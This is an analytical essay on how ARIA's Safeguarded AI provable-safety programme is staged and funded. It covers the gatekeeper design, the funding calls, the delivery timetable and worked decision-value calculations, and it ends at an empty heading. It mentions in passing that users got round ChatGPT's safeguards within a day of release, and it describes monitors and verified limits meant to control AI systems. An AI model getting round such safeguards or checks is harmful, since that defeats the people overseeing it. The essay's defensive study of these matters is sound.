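# Stage gates, stopping criteria and interim progress measures in provable-safety research programmes

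## What a provable-safety programme tries to show, and why it is funded in stages

Provable safety is an approach to building AI systems and other software for uses where failure would have serious consequences. It aims to prove mathematically, under stated assumptions, that a system stays within a safety specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The approach extends formal verification, a branch of computer science in which engineers use machine-checked proofs to show that a program or chip meets its specification. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has committed £59m to a provable-safety programme called Safeguarded AI. The full goal may be more than a decade away and the funding lasts three to four years, so ARIA has to decide what to continue, change or drop based on partial results.

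### Testing and proof

Developers mostly judge the safety of AI systems by testing them, but a test covers only the cases somebody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. By contrast, if engineers prove that a program never writes outside its own area of memory, the result holds for every input the program could receive, including ones no attacker has thought of yet.

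Engineers have known how to write such proofs for decades but have mostly not done so, because they take so much work. Verifying seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals. That is roughly 340 lines per person per year. Finding a proof is hard, but checking a finished one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues say a program of a few hundred lines can do it. Nobody therefore has to trust the person or AI that found the proof. An unreliable AI model can search through a vast number of candidate arguments, and a small checker that humans have examined will reject the bad ones. The bet on provable-safety research rests on this difference between finding and checking, and on the expectation that AI will keep getting better at finding proofs.

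### The gatekeeper design

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposed putting a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world. The gatekeeper would let the system act only within limits people had agreed for a given use, and only with quantitative evidence that it would stay inside them. Balancing an electricity grid was one suggested use, and a lucrative one. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7bn over 2022/3. An example of a grid controller, with invented numbers, can illustrate all five parts of the design.

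The world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. For the grid, it would consist of equations for how frequency and voltage respond when a power station changes its output, together with probabilities for events such as a generator failing. Engineers may be unwilling to say how likely some events are, such as a sudden evening surge in demand, but willing to say that demand will stay between two limits. The model can then use a range instead of a probability, and the proof has to hold for every course that demand could take within that range. AI models would help to draft the world model and human experts would audit it, since everything later depends on it.

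The specification is written in terms of the world model's variables. Suppose it requires that, from any normal operating state, the probability of a blackout in the next 24 hours is at most 1 in 10,000. "Normal" and "blackout" must each be defined using those variables, such as frequency falling below a stated value. Nobody could write this requirement without a world model, because it concerns the grid, and a specification limited to the controller's inputs and outputs cannot include the grid's behaviour. Dalrymple also wanted specifications that compare outcomes with what would have happened had the AI done nothing, so that a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway need not count against the controller.

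The AI system proposes an action or, as in this case, a controller, which is a neural network that sets the output of generators and batteries every half hour. Some networks are much easier to prove things about than others, and Dalrymple planned to train for that property.

Along with the controller, an AI model has to supply a proof certificate, which is evidence that the property holds, in a form that a small trusted program can check whatever method produced it. Dalrymple lists many possible kinds. One family, which includes barrier certificates and supermartingales, works roughly as follows. The certificate is a risk score V, a function that gives every state of the grid a number, zero or above, with three properties:

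- In every normal starting state, V is at most 0.00005.
- In every blackout state, V is at least 1.
- From every state short of a blackout, and for any demand within the allowed range, one half-hour step under this controller raises the expected value of V by at most 0.000001.

A day has 48 such steps. A standard inequality in probability theory then limits the chance that V reaches 1 at any point in the day, and with it the chance of a blackout:

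$$P(\text{blackout within 24 hours}) \le 0.00005 + 48 \times 0.000001 = 0.000098$$

That is just under 1 in 10,000, which meets the specification. It may be infeasible to find such a function by hand for a real grid, but researchers can train a second neural network to serve as V.

The last part is the checker, which must confirm that the three properties hold for all states, whereas a test would sample only a few. The certificate must therefore include enough working to make the check a routine calculation. If the check succeeds, the controller may run. If it fails, the checker can return a counterexample for the AI to learn from, and a backup controller takes over, which performs less well but has stronger guarantees across a wider range of situations. After public feedback, Dalrymple widened the programme's thesis so that a complete proof was not always required, allowing estimates that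 converge on the right probability only as computing time grows.

A successful check proves something about the model of the grid, and how far the result applies to the actual grid depends on how accurate the model is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the bound over 48 half-hour steps is 95.3%. Model error could therefore add a risk of nearly 5%, several hundred times the 0.01% blackout risk allowed in the proof. Dalrymple planned to have monitors compare incoming data with the model while a controller ran, which would catch some of these errors in time.

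One objection is that the world is too complex to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, usually unstated. Both points seem right. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous long-range plans would be evidence that accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker than it appears, because the design relies on human experts auditing the model, and they can't audit one inside a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that accuracy and interpretability may conflict in models of human behaviour.

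Specifications can also go wrong by leaving out an attack or failure that matters, and the proof will still be valid. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, strongly advocates these methods, but *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) calls getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "genuinely hard".

### Three areas and three doubts

ARIA works under its own Act of Parliament, passed in 2022. Science|Business, a research-policy outlet, describes it as modelled at least in part on DARPA, the US defence research agency, with £800m to invest and programme directors who have large budgets and the freedom to use them. Safeguarded AI was its second programme, and ARIA announced the £59m as funding over four years. Work began in mid-2024, and Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, gives the end of 2027 as the closing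 date.

Dalrymple split the work into three technical areas, ARIA's name for the major divisions of a programme, and set each one against a claim that sceptics commonly made:

- Tooling (Technical Area 1, at first called "Scaffolding") took on the claim that real-world safety is beyond the reach of any formal specification. The answer was to be a tool with which experts who are not mathematicians could write models and specifications of power grids or epidemics, along with a proof language and a checker.
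- Machine learning (Technical Area 2) faced the claim that, even with a specification in hand, training an AI system that provably satisfies it would not be economically competitive. Here the planned demonstration was a controller for some complex and significant system, in simulation, with verifiable bounds on risk and better performance and resilience than controllers that lack certificates.
- Applications (Technical Area 3, renumbered 2 in 2026) addressed the suspicion that nobody would use such systems even if they existed, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. To refute it, some organisation would have to keep one running in production.

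The doubts are largely independent, so resolving one does little to resolve the others. ARIA could fund an excellent modelling language and still learn almost nothing about whether a grid operator would buy a certified controller. Dalrymple held that success in any one of the areas would make the programme worthwhile, and that success in all three would show a viable path to safe transformative AI. The programme therefore has several chances to produce something valuable, but a good result in one area is only weak evidence that the whole will succeed.

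### Why interim results are hard to judge

The goals in the original thesis extended well past 2027. Dalrymple hoped for a scientific consensus that people could use frontier AI only inside arrangements with quantitative guarantees, that such arrangements could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI systems, and that all this could happen in under 15 years. The programme covers about three and a half of those years. Dalrymple promised a proof of concept by its end, either a decision-support tool or an autonomous controller, that improves on existing operations in both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain. Ammann similarly defines success in the narrow sense as "credible proof points" and expects other people to produce the most consequential applications after the programme has closed.

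So even complete success in 2027 would leave open whether the method works at national scale, in other domains, or with AI systems far more capable than those in the demonstration. An interim result would be weaker evidence still. Halfway through, for example, a team might certify a controller for a model grid with ten nodes, when a real grid has thousands. As Ammann notes, proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, so the ten-node result might be substantial progress or very little.

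Progress in theory is even harder to assess. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on its funded projects describes the intended output of more than twenty theory projects as a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and certificates. Experts can judge whether such a document is rigorous, but nobody will know whether it is useful until other teams have built software on it and someone has tried to describe a real system with that software. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a missing proof may mean that the approach cannot work or that the team needed six more months.

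Funding in stages is a compromise between two risks. A funder who waits for clear evidence will probably have spent the money before the evidence arrives, while one who demands early signs of practical value will tend to cut the foundational work first, since it produces the fewest such signs. In staged funding, the funder pays for a limited piece of work, looks at what it taught, and then decides about the next piece. ARIA's first call followed this pattern. The official notice, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered an estimated £2.9m, about 5% of the programme's budget, for 12 months of theory work by several teams, with an option to add money, scope and time to any contract later.

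### The terms of staged funding

A milestone is a deliverable or result that a funder expects from a team by a set date. Under ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call, for example, each development team has six weeks of every eight-week cycle to build and formally verify a system or component.

A gate is a planned decision point at which further money depends on what the funder has learned. Dalrymple planned one for the software behind the toolkit. One or two software organisations would first work out requirements with the theory teams, and a much larger award to build the software would follow only if that went well. A team can reach every milestone and still fail a gate, because the work may show that the next stage is not worth funding.

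A stopping criterion, or kill criterion, is a condition, ideally with a date, that the funder agrees in advance to treat as a reason to end a line of work. For the imaginary grid project, it might be "stop if no team has certified a controller for a 100-node grid within 18 months". If a gate has no such criteria, the funder decides based on whatever seems persuasive at the time.

Down-selection means cutting a set of funded teams or application areas to the few that continue to the next phase. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working in the applications area in April 2025. In the thesis, Dalrymple expected two to four full teams after this wider first phase.

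Redirection, which ARIA calls a pivot, means moving money and effort to a different objective while the programme continues. ARIA redirected Safeguarded AI in 2025 and 2026, when it cancelled the machine-learning area, moved the £18m earmarked for it to tooling, and shifted the applications work towards cybersecurity.

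## Choosing the phases and their order

Choosing which part of Safeguarded AI to fund first was awkward because the parts depended on one another. An early layout of the thesis from ARIA (2024) shows them as a stack, with theory at the bottom, then the software for storing models and checking proofs, then the user interfaces and machine learning, and applications on top. Building from the bottom up was complicated because the lower layers also needed things from the upper ones. Theorists needed example problems from real power grids or hospitals to know what their language had to describe. The software teams needed the machine-learning team to tell them how a training loop would call the proof checker, and the machine-learning team needed the checker before it could train anything against it.

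### Four ordering rules

The most obvious rule is to do prerequisites first. It suits work in which each step needs only the steps before it. Its main drawback is time. ARIA's calls allowed about 24 months for theory, 27 for the proof-checking software, 24 for machine learning and 17 for the last phase of applications. Done one after another, these would take 92 months, but the programme has about 42. Even if teams spent half of every contract waiting for other teams, and a strict sequence removed that wait, the work would take 46 months. The rule also delays evidence of usefulness until the end.

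When two parts depend on each other, no order satisfies the rule, and one has to start with a stand-in for the other. A team might write a grid model by hand before the modelling language is ready. One of the open questions Dalrymple listed in the thesis was how each area could start as early as possible, perhaps by using a preliminary version of whatever it depended on.

Funding the most doubtful step first has a different purpose. If the programme is going to fail, the funder finds out before paying for the rest. Taken literally, though, the rule can waste money, because the most doubtful step may also be the most expensive. Suppose that a programme needs both A and B to succeed, and that the funder stops if the first one fails. Write c for the cost of a step and q for its chance of failure. Expected spending with A first is

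$$c_A + (1 - q_A)\,c_B$$

and with B first it is the same expression with the letters swapped. Comparing the two, A should go first when

$$\frac{q_A}{c_A} > \frac{q_B}{c_B}$$

So the funder should start with the step that has the highest chance of failure per pound. ARIA planned to spend £5.4m on theory and £19m on machine learning. Suppose theory had a 40% chance of failing and machine learning 60% (both figures are invented). Starting with theory would cost £16.8m on average, and starting with machine learning £21.2m. Funding machine learning first would make sense only if it were at least about three and a half times as likely to fail as theory.

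This calculation makes two assumptions that fit Safeguarded AI badly. It assumes that a single failure ends the programme, whereas Dalrymple thought success in any one area would make the programme worthwhile. It also assumes that the funder can recognise a failure when the money runs out, which is hard with theoretical work. I therefore expect the formula to be more useful for explaining why cheap work should usually go early than for setting the exact order.

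Asking users first takes little effort and protects against building a tool that works but nobody wants. Users can describe their present problems well, but they are less able to judge a tool that doesn't exist, and they can tell a researcher it sounds useful without committing to anything. Needs gathered in 2025 may also be out of date by 2027.

If all the parts run in parallel, the programme lasts only as long as its longest contract, so Safeguarded AI would take 30 months instead of 92. Teams can also adjust to one another while their designs are still easy to change. But the funder commits money to every part before learning from any of them, and a team that guesses wrongly about another team's output has to redo its work. Within machine learning, Dalrymple saw no alternative to working in parallel, and told applicants not to tackle the area's four objectives (building world models, reasoning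 from them, verifying safety and training controllers) in isolation or in sequence. Training a controller requires a verifier to reject unsafe actions, the verifier requires a world model, and some approaches need the reasoning tools to check that the world model is consistent.

### The order of the calls

ARIA's calls followed a mixture of these rules. Together they offered about £56m of the £59m.

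| Call | Opened | Money on offer | First stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | April 2024 | £3.5m, then £1.9m | 10 to 16 exploratory projects |
| Applications | August 2024 | £5.4m, then over £8m | About ten pilots |
| Sociotechnical work | October 2024 | £3.4m | Research on how groups should agree on acceptable risks |
| Software | February 2025 | £14.2m | 12 months of requirements and early designs |
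| Machine learning, Phase 1 | April 2025 | £1m | Up to five teams writing proposals |
| Machine learning, Phase 2 | June 2025 | £18m | One award for the whole area |

Theory went first because, as Dalrymple explained in the call, most of the programme's thesis depended on whether that work made progress. The work was also fairly cheap and its success was in doubt, which were further reasons to start with it. Each team had only to pick a problem whose answer the eventual solution might plausibly require, and did not need a complete plan for the language. ARIA would then choose one team to lead the writing of a single language definition in the second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026. It planned to decide on that phase in March 2025, based on about six months of work, since contracts were due by early September 2024.

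Dalrymple had planned to open the applications call last, but moved it to second place after feedback on the thesis, so that users' needs could shape the tools while the other teams were still designing them. The pilot teams were to find out what customers needed, locate data and write models of their own domains by hand. Dalrymple wanted each team to arrange these models as a series of problems, from simple to complex, which theorists could use as test cases and the whole programme could use as benchmarks. These stand-in models let both the theory and applications teams start work. The pilots were due to begin in November or December 2024, about three months after the theory contracts, so the two areas ran largely in parallel.

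Dalrymple opened the sociotechnical call in October 2024, with £3.4m set aside for it. The software call followed in February 2025. The thesis had planned a small first award and a larger second one, but Dalrymple offered awards for the full term, 27 months for the proof-checking software and 30 for the interfaces, with a go/no-go decision after 12 months. Longer awards probably made it easier to recruit, and Dalrymple expected some teams to hire staff after winning. But they also made stopping harder, because ARIA would have to end a running contract rather than just withhold a second award.

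Machine learning was third in the thesis's planned sequence but came last. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* had invited possible founders and partner organisations to come forward before the first call. Dalrymple then split the funding into two phases. In Phase 1, up to five teams of one or two full-time people would share £1m and spend 3.5 months developing proposals. In Phase 2, one non-profit organisation would receive £18m to do all the research. The stated aims were to let more teams prepare thorough proposals and to reduce the risk of the large award.

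That risk was unusually concentrated because a single machine-learning organisation would hold nearly a third of the programme's budget, whereas if one of a dozen theory projects failed, the others could carry on. Dalrymple wanted only one such organisation because the research could be misused if it leaked, and so needed strong security and governance. ARIA therefore could not spread the risk by funding rivals, and had to learn what it could about the candidates before choosing one.

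Going last would have left the organisation only two years of the programme, since it was due to start in early 2026. But it also meant that the £18m was still unspent when ARIA cancelled the area. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the cancellation to the speed of frontier AI progress.

### The 2025 delivery timetable

Dalrymple gave machine-learning applicants a timetable of the main deliveries so that they could plan around the other areas. The last column below combines this timetable with the requirements in the calls for those areas.

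| Due | Delivery | Dependence on the machine-learning team |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Initial requirements for the software and interfaces | Direct: the team had to sign them off |
| July 2026 | Choice of two to four application areas | Slight: fit with the team's emerging work was one criterion |
| September 2026 | Full specification of the modelling, specification and proof language | None stated |
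| August or September 2027 | Finished software and interfaces | Direct: the team's organisation would take over maintenance |
| End of 2027 | Deployable products or real pilot deployments | Direct: products would use the team's AI tools |

The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that determines the earliest date a programme can finish. Here it ran from the language specification through the software to the products. The software teams had 11 or 12 months to implement the finished language, and the application teams then had three or four months with the finished software. If the language had been four months late and the implementation had taken as long as planned, the software would have been ready about when the programme closed.

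Slack is how long a task can slip without delaying the end of the project. The three or four months were not all slack, because the application teams needed some of that time to connect their products to the final software and test them. If that took three months, which would be quick for a product meant to help run an electricity grid, at most one month of slack remained.

ARIA would also choose the application areas about two months before the theorists handed over the language specification, so it might pick an area that the language turned out to describe badly. The software teams' requirements were due four months before the handover, and their go/no-go decision, 12 months after a June 2025 start, would come about three months before it. ARIA would therefore have to judge how well those teams understood an unfinished language. By the handover, 15 of the 27 months in the proof-checking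 contracts would have passed.

In practice, the work was less sequential than these dates suggest. A dissertation-length document exists in draft well before its handover, and Dalrymple planned quarterly meetings where teams could compare their designs. The application teams were also supposed to work with prototypes during their second phase instead of waiting for the finished tools. Choosing the areas two months early may have mattered little if the drafts were good by then. The actual slack in the schedule depended on how closely the drafts and prototypes matched the final versions, which ARIA could not know in 2025.

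The schedule already showed some sign of slipping. In August 2024 Dalrymple expected to choose the second-phase applications in early 2026, as the pilots' funding ran out that March. By April 2025 the date had moved to July 2026. The closing date had not changed, so the delay cut the time for building products to about 17 months.

Three of the five deliveries depended directly on the machine-learning team, which ARIA never appointed. The first problem would have been the requirements due in May 2026. Even if ARIA had made the award on time, the winner could have been a new organisation with four or five months to hire engineers, set up secure computing and decide what it needed from the software. Holding the call third, in autumn 2024, might have given the winner about six more months.

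The software handover was a less visible weakness. The proof-checking contracts would end in about September 2027, just as the application teams began using the finished product. The machine-learning organisation was to maintain the code from then on. Without that organisation, ARIA had to find someone else to fix faults during the final months. The interface contracts ran until about December 2027, so those teams could support their own part. The products also needed another source of AI assistance for writing models and finding proofs. Only the language specification could go ahead much as planned.

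### What a small first phase can show

A small first phase is good at revealing problems that appear as soon as work starts. One of Dalrymple's application pilots might discover that a grid operator will not share its data, or that the programme cannot help with the operator's real difficulty. The pilots had 12 to 15 months and an average of about £540,000 each. By the end, each team was supposed to show that it understood its customers' requirements and had a credible route to deployment. The programme could learn all of this without a working proof checker. A pilot gives weaker evidence about whether users would adopt the final product, because taking part in a study commits an organisation to much less than relying on a new controller does.

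Machine-learning Phase 1 was mostly a test of teams and plans. Its only substantial deliverable was a full application for Phase 2, with up to ten pages on five technical questions and up to forty on nine organisational ones. Dalrymple asked for details of the board, the legal structure, security and recruitment, preferably with letters from people who had agreed to join if the bid succeeded. Applicants also needed conditional commitments of at least £3.6m from other funders. These letters and funding commitments are better evidence than a well-written plan, because other people have to pledge their own work or money.

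Phase 1 teams could also meet Dalrymple and the programme's scientific director, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, at least twice, for about 90 minutes each time. Repeated meetings can show how a team responds to criticism, which is hard to judge from a document. Teams that had not taken part in Phase 1 could still apply for Phase 2, though ARIA would know less about them. ARIA also kept the right not to fund any team.

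None of this could show whether AI could produce useful controllers with guarantees for a complex system, which was the hard technical step. Five teams of one or two people working for 3.5 months amount to between 18 and 35 person-months, and most of the required pages were about organisation. Dalrymple acknowledged that nobody yet knew which approaches would be most effective, and said the purpose of the research was to find out. Applicants were encouraged to list many hypotheses and to expect to drop most of them. They also had to propose metrics and use off-the-shelf tools to set a baseline for each, but ARIA would measure the team's own progress against those baselines only after the award.

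A first phase can provide some evidence about a hard technical step if the problem has small versions. Dalrymple looked for application areas where a problem could grow from almost trivial to a size at which solving it would transform the field. A Phase 1 team could have tried to certify controllers for grids with five, ten and twenty nodes, and reported how quickly the effort grew. If the effort had grown tenfold at each doubling, ARIA would have had a reason to doubt the approach before spending £18m. A slower rise would have been encouraging, but would not have shown that the method could handle thousands of nodes.

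The more a first phase leaves unresolved, the more the funder needs another decision point during the main award. The software teams had one after 12 months. For the machine-learning award, Dalrymple planned technical milestones and quarterly reports over two years, but described no equivalent go/no-go decision. So ARIA would have made its only large planned decision in December 2025, when it knew a good deal about the applicants but very little about whether their methods would work.

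## Working out what a decision point is worth

A decision point is worth paying for if its result could change what the funder does next. Some projects are too unlikely to succeed to justify committing to full funding, but can still be worth starting because a cheap first phase can show which of them deserve more money. The funder then loses little on the failures and keeps most of the gain from the successes.

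### An illustrative gate

Suppose that Phase 1 of a project costs £1m and Phase 2 costs £18m, the amounts ARIA offered for machine learning. The other figures are invented. Success is worth £150m, and before any work starts the funder puts the chance of success at 10%. Committing to both phases at once would cost £19m for an expected benefit of £15m, an expected loss of £4m, so the funder should refuse.

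Now suppose a gate between the phases passes 80% of the projects that would eventually succeed and 20% of those that would not. Of 1,000 projects, 100 would succeed, and the gate passes 80 of them. It also passes 180 of the other 900. In total, 260 projects (26%) pass, and about 31% of those would succeed. Of the 740 that fail the gate, only 20, or under 3%, would have succeeded.

The funder should continue when

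$$p_1 V > C$$

where p₁ is the probability of success after the gate result, V is the value of success and C is the cost still to come. With £18m to spend and £150m to gain, the break-even probability is 12%. A pass is well above that and a fail is well below it, so the funder should follow the gate in both cases.

To value the whole plan in advance, write p for the original probability of success, a for the share of would-be successes that pass, b for the share of would-be failures that pass, and c₁ and c₂ for the costs of the two phases. Then

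$$\text{value} = p\,a\,V - [\,p\,a + (1-p)\,b\,]\,c_2 - c_1$$

which here is £12m − £4.68m − £1m, or about £6.3m. The project has the same costs and the same chance of success as before, and only the right to stop has changed.

Decision points add the most value to long shots with large prizes. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives the example of a start-up that needs $11m and has a 1% chance of being worth $1bn. Funding it outright loses $1m on average. If a test could show whether the chance was 10% or zero, an investor should be willing to pay up to $8.9m for the test alone.

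### The quality of the test

Most of the value in the example comes from how well the gate separates good projects from bad ones.

| Gate | Would-be successes that pass | Would-be failures that pass | All projects that pass | Chance of success after a pass | Value of the staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 10% | 100% | £12.2m |
| Good | 80% | 20% | 26% | 31% | £6.3m |
| Equally strict, less accurate | 44% | 24% | 26% | 17% | £0.9m |
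| Weak | 60% | 40% | 42% | 14% | £0.4m |
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% | −£1m |

The second and third gates both reject 74% of projects, but one is worth seven times as much as the other. A funder that reports only how many projects it stopped therefore reveals little about whether its gates work. In *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, Mellnik and Scannell (2025) similarly criticise the standard way of valuing drugs in development for using the pass rate at each stage and ignoring how many of the passes were mistakes. In their simulated trial, 39% of drugs passed regardless of how well the trial predicted commercial success.

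The gate also includes the people who interpret the results. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, count a go/no-go committee as a test whose accuracy can fall far below what its evidence allows if members are biased or careless, or ask for the wrong information. They also point out that accuracy is very hard to measure before projects succeed or fail. It is even harder to measure in provable safety, where there are few finished projects. The funder can still calculate how accurate the gate would need to be. If it makes both kinds of mistake equally often, it must be right about 59% of the time for the plan in the example to break even.

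The starting probability is just as uncertain. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014) compared the scores that partners at a successful venture capital firm gave their investments at the start with the eventual returns, and found a correlation of only 0.1. A rough estimate is enough for the decision, though. With the good gate, the plan is worth starting if the probability is above about 4%, and the gate can change the decision if the probability is below about 35%.

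### Money already spent

The continuation rule leaves out the £1m spent on Phase 1 because the funder cannot recover it either way. If the chance of success after the gate is 12.5%, Phase 2 has an expected benefit of £18.75m and costs £18m, so it is just worth funding. A funder who added the £1m to the cost would wrongly stop.

The same logic makes a project harder to stop as it nears completion. Once the team has spent £12m of the £18m, £6m remains and the break-even probability is 4%. The funder might then be right to finish a project it would not have started at those odds. To an outsider, this can look the same as continuing only because of the money already spent, which is a mistake that stopping criteria are meant to prevent.

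McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that it is often rational to take past spending into account, because it carries information, affects reputations or leaves less money and time. This is compatible with the rule, because each effect changes one of the rule's other terms. For example, if a team has spent its whole budget and done half the work, the funder should raise its estimate of C.

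Stopping a project costs more if it damages the funder's reputation. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that founders may avoid investors known for abandoning projects, and that investors who promise patience will tend to choose less experimental projects because they have given up much of the benefit of a gate. Suppose cancelling costs £2m in notice payments and lost goodwill. The break-even probability falls to 10.7%, because the funder now saves only £16m by stopping. The plan's value falls to about £4.8m, because 74% of projects incur the cancellation cost.

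### Roberts and Weitzman's model

The continuation rule assumes that the gate is the last one. If there will be other chances to stop, the rule is too strict, because the funder can pay for the next stage without committing to the rest. The economists Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman worked out a rule for this case. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, consider a project that goes through stages in a fixed order. Every stage costs money and reveals something about the final benefit, but the funder receives that benefit only by completing all of them. At any moment, three quantities describe the project:

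- C is the expected cost of finishing it.
- μ is the expected benefit if the funder finishes it whatever happens, before subtracting that cost.
- σ is the standard deviation of the benefit, a measure of how far the remaining work could move the estimate.

They assume that the benefit follows a normal distribution, that σ shrinks in proportion to C as the work proceeds, and that the funder can review the project at any time. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to continue whenever

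$$C \le E[\,Y \mid Y \ge \mu\,] = \sigma\,\frac{\phi(\mu/\sigma)}{1-\Phi(\mu/\sigma)}$$

Here Y is a normal random variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The middle expression is the average of Y over the cases where it is at least μ, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. There is no simple intuition for the formula, but its effect is easy to see with numbers. For a project with £19m still to spend, it gives these thresholds:

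| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Lowest expected benefit (μ) at which to continue |
|---|---|
| None | £19m |
| £9.5m | £14.9m |
| £19m | £5.7m |
| £23.8m | £0 |
| £38m | −£19.7m |

With no uncertainty, the project has to cover its full cost. As uncertainty grows, the threshold falls, and once σ is more than about 1.25 times C, the project can be worth continuing even if its expected benefit is below zero. An example might be a new technology that will probably turn out worse than the one it would replace. The funder would not have to use it if it were worse, and further research might show that it is much better. Roberts and Weitzman compare this to oil exploration. A company may expect to lose money by drilling in a field and still be right to pay for a cheap seismic test, because it will drill only if the result is good.

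Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, give a two-stage version that is easier to follow. The first stage costs K₁ and moves the expected benefit up or down by σ₁, with equal probability. The second costs K₂, and the funder pays for it only after good news. The project is worth starting when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu + \sigma_1 - K_2) > K_1$$

Suppose a programme has two stages, costing £1m and £18m, and an expected benefit of £15m if both are completed. The first stage is equally likely to raise or lower that estimate by the same amount. If the funder can stop after the first stage, the programme is worth starting when that amount is more than £5m. Without the right to stop, the expected benefit would have to exceed £19m, the total cost of both stages.

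They then used the full model to assess whether the US government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. In their main case, a $10bn programme would remove $10 a barrel of uncertainty (one standard deviation) about the fuel's cost before companies built an industry producing a million barrels a day. If the government had to commit everything at the start, these figures imply that the fuel would need to be about $2.50 a barrel cheaper than oil to justify the programme. With continuous review, the programme was worth starting even if the fuel looked up to $11 more expensive than oil. In 1980 they estimated that it would be $14 more expensive, but modest growth in oil prices would have brought the gap below $11, so they recommended starting.

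They also said that the government should drop the programme if expectations merely stayed the same for some time. The early stages were worth funding because they might bring very good news, but that becomes less likely as the money is spent and the uncertainty shrinks. A provable-safety project funded as a long shot should therefore continue past each gate only if its prospects have improved.

### The number of gates

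When Weitzman and colleagues allowed only one review, at the end of the development programme, the acceptable extra cost was less than half as large. They suspected that three or four reviews would give nearly the same answer as continuous ones. But the benefit of another gate depends on what the funder already knows. Suppose the illustrative project has a second gate after half of the £18m has been spent, and that this gate is as accurate as the good one, with errors independent of the first gate's. A project that passed the first gate and failed the second would have a 10% chance of success. With only £9m left to spend, the break-even chance is 6%, so the funder should continue anyway and the second gate is worth nothing. To affect the decision, it would have to come before the team had spent £3m.

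If the first gate was the weak one, however, a project that failed the second gate would have a 4% chance of success, and the funder should stop. The option to stop adds about £0.9m to a plan that was worth only £0.4m. A midway review is therefore most useful after an uninformative first phase, such as the one ARIA planned for machine learning.

Provable-safety work may also reveal more about costs than Roberts and Weitzman assume. In their model, nothing learned during the project helps predict later costs, so only the average cost matters. The formula therefore undervalues an early stage that could reveal, for example, that certifying a full-sized grid would cost ten times the budget.

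### Values nobody can estimate

Nobody knows what success in provable safety is worth. The Government Actuary's Department's *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026) explains that transformational projects are generally hard to value because they are meant to change the conditions on which the forecasts depend. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) says that a benefit-cost ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value for money. This lets public bodies fund work they can't value precisely, but it doesn't help them decide when to stop.

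Gates are also pointless if the estimated value of success, V, is very large. Dalrymple put the value of full deployment in a critical sector at billions of pounds. If V is £2bn, even the 3% chance of success left after a failed gate is worth £54m, so the funder should spend the £18m whether or not the programme passes. In the example, the gate no longer affects the decision once V is above about £670m.

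But Safeguarded AI would not produce that £2bn alone, because other organisations would have to build and pay for most of the deployment. Some of the benefit might also arrive without the programme. If success raised the chance of a £2bn benefit by 7.5 percentage points, success would be worth £150m. The funder can also judge whether V is above £71m, the level above which the staged plan is worth starting, which is easier than choosing an exact figure.

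With a fixed budget, the remaining cost should be measured by the benefit the money could produce elsewhere. If another project would produce £3 of benefit for every £1 spent, spending £18m here gives up £54m of benefit. The break-even probability then rises to 36%, and even a pass at the good gate is not enough to justify continuing.

### Gates that measure presentation

The threat of cancellation gives teams a reason to make their interim results look good. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) shows this in a model of venture capital. *Financing Constraints* (2026) gives examples from start-ups, such as offering steep discounts to bring sales forward or redefining a metric. A team on a proof project might similarly choose an unusually easy component to verify. Staging may not increase total manipulation, however. *Manipulation and Fraud with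 Staged Financing* (2015) finds that two rounds of short-term funding can lead to either more or less manipulation than long-term funding does.

Good presentation can make a single gate much less useful. In the example, suppose that half of the bad projects that should have failed the gate pass because they are well presented. A pass then means a 13% chance of success instead of 31%, and the plan has a slightly negative value.

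A gate can also measure presentation even when everyone is honest. ARIA's contest for the machine-learning award, for example, would have compared teams and plans without testing their methods. If winning such a contest raises the estimated chance of success only from 10% to 11%, the funder should not pay for Phase 2, even if the winner is far better than its rivals.

### Delay

Gates take time, and Weitzman and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the timing and speed of development. In the illustrative project, a delay that reduces the value of success by 10% costs the staged plan £1.2m. The good gate would still be worth having, but a 5% reduction is enough to cancel the weak gate's benefit.

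The programme had a fixed closing date, and machine learning work would have started about nine months after the first call opened. Choosing a team would have taken some of that time anyway, so only the rest counts as delay caused by the gate. Waiting can also help if outside tools are improving. If Phase 2 became £3m cheaper in the meantime, the staged plan would gain about £0.8m.

### Partial success

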